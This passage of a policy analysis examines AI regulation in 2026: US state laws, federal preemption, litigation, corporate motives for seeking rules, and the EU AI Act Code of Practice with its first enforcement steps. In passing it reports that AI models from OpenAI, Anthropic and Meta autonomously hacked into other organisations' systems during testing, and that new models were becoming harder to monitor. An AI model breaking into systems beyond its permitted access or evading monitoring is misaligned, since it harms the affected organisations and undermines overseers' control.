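States are a more immediate source of binding rules. Duball notes that most state efforts concern narrower matters such as chatbots and automated decisions, but in 2025 California and New York passed laws requiring large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argued that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens.

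Federal preemption could remove the pressure from state laws. Cruz said any federal standard must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and Roll Call reports that both he and the administration have favoured overriding them. Earlier attempts in Congress to do so failed. Companies therefore have to consider that a federal law could either add to state requirements or replace them.

A lighter law that overrides state rules could pass and still do little to discipline companies. Suppose a strict law would cost a company 100 and has a 10% chance of passing, while the lighter law would cost it 30 and has a 30% chance. The lighter law is three times as likely to pass, but its expected cost is slightly lower, at 9 rather than 10. If support in Congress is moving from strict laws to lighter ones, regulation is becoming more likely without becoming a greater threat to companies.

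Lawsuits can impose costs without any new law. Plaintiffs in the class action against OpenAI allege that the Hugging Face breach violated a California statute on computer access and fraud, and that the incident's autonomous nature is not a sufficient defence. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Wildeford pointed out that voluntary promises can raise this risk, because courts often judge negligence by what comparable companies do. If most leading developers hire outside auditors, a developer that does not may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

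For now, the federal threat looks too weak to make a company keep an expensive promise. State laws and lawsuits put more pressure on developers, but that pressure does not depend on whether a company honours the accord. A developer that ignored its auditor would face much the same state rules as one that followed the auditor's advice.

### Companies that ask for regulation

The theory assumes that companies prefer no action to regulation, which fits badly with what some AI executives have said. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. He also wrote that the company had long advocated "well-considered regulation", even when critics accused it of regulatory capture, meaning that it wanted rules that served its own interests. Duball reports that many of the developers at the White House meeting had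 joined the calls to pace development. Developers can call for a slowdown without calling for a law, and after the meeting Amodei said only that the means of addressing the risks were "still under discussion".

On the sincere reading, which is Amodei's own, executives ask for rules because they think the technology is dangerous and commercial incentives push companies to neglect the danger. They need not be selfless to want such rules. Wildeford compares the industry to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company cuts corners for fear of falling behind, although all would be better off if none did. Suppose a safety measure is worth 25 to each company if the whole industry adopts it. It costs a company 10 if its rivals must adopt it too, but 40 if it acts alone and loses customers. No company will adopt it alone, yet each would gain 15 from a law that bound them all.

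Threatening a company with a law it wants passed achieves nothing. The threat can still influence companies that expect the law to hurt them more than it helps. Both kinds of company in an industry may sign the same promise for opposite reasons.

The critics Amodei mentions hold the strategic reading, suspecting that companies ask for regulation to shape it, as Alcoa did with climate legislation. Schatz doubted that companies heading for the largest stock market flotations in history would put safety ahead of shareholder profit, though he did not discuss regulatory capture. The reports that Zuckerberg drafted the accord fit the critics' suspicion, but someone who sincerely wanted a workable agreement might also have offered to write it.

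Preemption gives companies a further motive to ask for federal rules. If state laws cost a developer 60 and a federal law replacing them would cost 40, the developer would save 20 under the federal law, so it has reason to ask for that law whatever its executives believe about safety. Even a company that dislikes regulation can therefore ask for federal rules, because the alternative is a set of state laws.

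A company's general statements don't show whether it is sincere or strategic, because either kind of company would ask for well-considered rules. Its positions on particular provisions would be better evidence. A developer that supported giving a government board 45 days with each new model, in a bill that left state laws in place, would be accepting constraints that a purely strategic company would try to avoid. Signing the accord is much weaker evidence of sincerity, since each company hires its own auditor and can withdraw without a legal penalty.

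## The EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code backed by a law in force

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Since 2 August 2025, it has imposed duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. Such a model can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into their products. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with these duties, which still apply to companies that refuse the Code.

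### The duties and the Code

Article 53 covers every provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. A provider must document its model, give the firms that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose that risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the European Commission, providers of these models must notify it about the models, evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

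The Act leaves open how much testing is enough and what a copyright policy should contain, and the Code supplies that detail. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, organised the drafting under Article 56. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text, and about a thousand participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and the creative industries commented on successive drafts. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the Commission had confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool.

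The code was drafted under a threat, because Article 56 allowed the Commission to impose its own common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. A company that disliked a draft had to consider whether rules written by officials alone would be worse.

The Code has three chapters, and a company can sign them separately:

- Transparency, under which signatories keep up-to-date documentation on each model for the AI Office and for firms that build on it;
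- Copyright, under which they adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including respect for website owners who opt out of having their content collected;
- Safety and Security, which matters only for the most advanced models. Signatories write a safety framework, report to the AI Office on each model and, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, keep detailed safety records for at least ten years.

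Signing the Code brings goodwill more than legal protection. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises signatories "increased trust", and Bertuzzi reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Article 101 supports the expectation of smaller fines, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But signatories do not get a legal presumption that they comply, which Article 53 reserves for companies that follow formal European standards.

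A company that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that such a company compare its measures with those in the Code, and warn that it may receive more requests for information.

### How this differs from a threat to legislate

In Segerson and Miceli's model, a company makes a promise to forestall a law that might pass. The AI Act has already passed, so a company can only choose how to comply. Suppose following the Code would cost it 50, while its own method would cost 40 plus another 15 to defend to the Commission. It would sign the Code because that costs less, even if it thought the Code was needlessly strict.

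The company could also decide not to comply at all, depending on how likely the AI Office is to detect a breach and how it would respond. Any fine falls on the company that broke the rules, which removes much of the free-riding problem that comes with threatening a whole industry.

The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) calls the Code a "co-regulatory instrument", and co-regulation is the best of the three labels. Self-regulation is clearly wrong, because a statute sets the Code's subject matter and a public body organised the drafting and approved the result. Regulated self-regulation is closer, but independent experts wrote the Code, while AI companies and their critics commented on it. Co-regulation fits because public authorities and private participants shaped the Code together.

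The arrangement does look partly like regulated self-regulation, because under the Safety and Security chapter each company writes its own safety framework and decides how much risk it will accept, within limits set by the Code. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents, which are systems that act with little human supervision.

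### Who signed and who refused

The code had 26 initial signatories in August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21. Seven are large American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and ServiceNow. The other fourteen are Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Dweve, Domyn, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. None of the large developers that signed at the start has left.

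The Commission lists xAI separately because the company signed only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. TechInformed reported that the company accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". No Chinese companies were among the first signatories, and the best-known Chinese developers still have not signed.

Meta refused the whole Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Meta did sign another EU code backed by law, on labelling AI-generated content, in July 2026, according to MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026). It also signed the White House accord, while Amazon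 and Microsoft signed the Code but not the accord.

A company that signs the code may still object to the law. Mistral was among several European companies that asked the EU to delay the Act by two years, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The Commission declined, and Mistral signed the code.

No study appears to have compared how well signatories and other companies comply. The European Commission says that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are implementing it, but that is a general statement by the regulator. Signing did not prevent accidents, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed before their models broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also mentions a hacking incident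 involving a model from Meta, which had not signed. These cases are too few to show which group is safer.

Counting the Commission's requests for information would not settle the question either, if companies receive more of them simply for not signing the Code. The summaries of training content would be a fairer test, because Article 53 requires one from every provider. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers have published only a cursory summary or none. Researchers could check how many of those developers had signed the Code.

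### The powers that began in August 2026

For the first year, providers had duties but the Commission could not enforce them. The Decoder observed that regulators depended on companies to volunteer access to their most advanced models. OpenAI offered access to one of its models. Anthropic declined a meeting about its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that once the AI Office had its powers, it would make sure it got access if needed, IAPP reported.

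According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Anthropic had offered the cybersecurity agency access by June 2026. The theory predicts that companies will cooperate more as enforcement approaches, but bad publicity could have had the same effect.

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, matches them to the articles of the Act:

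| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it |
| 93 | Order corrections or measures to reduce risk; restrict a model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled |
| 101 | Impose fines |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The €15 million figure therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

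The Commission used Article 91 within a month. News reports give different dates for the first requests because some use the day the letters went out and others the day the Commission talked about them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates the requests to Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives 1 September, which is when the Commission spoke about the requests again.

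Reports also differ on who received them. Virkkunen described two sets of questions. The first went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions, and they had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen said that not every provider received these security questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some.

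The Commission did not name the companies in August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as companies under scrutiny. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the Euronews article, adds that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. At a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen described the requests in terms that closely match the August security questions, so the requests may be the same letters sent in August.

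In November, the Commission followed up by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission had not announced a fine or ordered a company to withdraw a model.

### The case that enforcement is real

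The AI Office can act without a new law or a parliamentary majority. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request for information, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering. The White House accord gives the American government no comparable power over a company that breaks its promises.

The EU has also shown that it will punish large American companies. At the end of July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the EU had fined large technology companies billions of euros over the previous week. The fines must have been under other laws, since the AI Office did not yet have its powers, but they suggest that Brussels does not always back down. Bertuzzi reports that in 2025 the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The Commission went ahead with the Code anyway and did not delay the rules on general-purpose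 models.

Disagreement among the authorities is less of a problem than it was over PVC, where two Commission departments wanted different policies. The AI Office alone enforces the rules on models, and the members of the European Parliament who have spoken up mostly want it to be tougher. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高 reported. But officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before they became public, according to Euronext.

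Member states have been slower, and only eight had named their national contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. In comments on a reform of the Act, published by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland supported considering a German suggestion to give countries more time. These delays mainly affect AI systems that national authorities supervise, and barely affect whether the AI Office can question OpenAI.

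The AI Office also has help finding breaches. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission describes a panel of 60 independent experts, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and another for firms that build on a provider's model. An employee who knows that a company skipped a test can report it without waiting for an inspection.

### The case that enforcement will be mild

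The Commission calls its compliance talks with providers a "first tool of choice" and says it may use its powers when talks are not enough. It said this approach would not change in August. Talks make sense when officials need a company's knowledge, but a company can use long talks to delay expensive changes.

The AI Office is small for the task. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. Virkkunen told Parliament in June that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The counts of 36 and over 40 may cover different people or dates, but either way a few dozen people have to check the work of some of the richest companies in the world, and much of the information they check comes from those companies. Uuk summarises an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers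 and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers say about their computing power and test results.

The law has gaps too. Article 111 gives companies until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The summer's hacks happened during tests, so legal experts dispute whether the Act covers them. The Commission could argue that Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for any advanced model that a company already sells, but that argument would not apply to unreleased models.

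Lawmakers have also postponed other parts of the Act. The rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education and the courts, were due to apply in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products that other EU laws regulate, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay does not affect the rules on general-purpose models, and the same reform added bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. But the delay shows companies that lobbying can still work after a law has passed.

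The American government could also press for leniency. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that EU leaders see the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November as a chance to revive talks on global AI rules. If those talks go well, American pressure on Brussels may ease. But the Commission might also avoid imposing a large fine on an American company during the negotiations.

The fine that companies expect matters more than the legal maximum. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. If complying would cost €100 million, a 7% chance of the maximum fine makes compliance worthwhile. If the company expects a fine of a tenth of the maximum, the chance has to be about 67%. An order to withdraw a model could cost far more than either fine, so even a small chance of one might be enough. But the Commission would probably want to evaluate a model before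 taking it off the market, and so far it has announced only requests for information.
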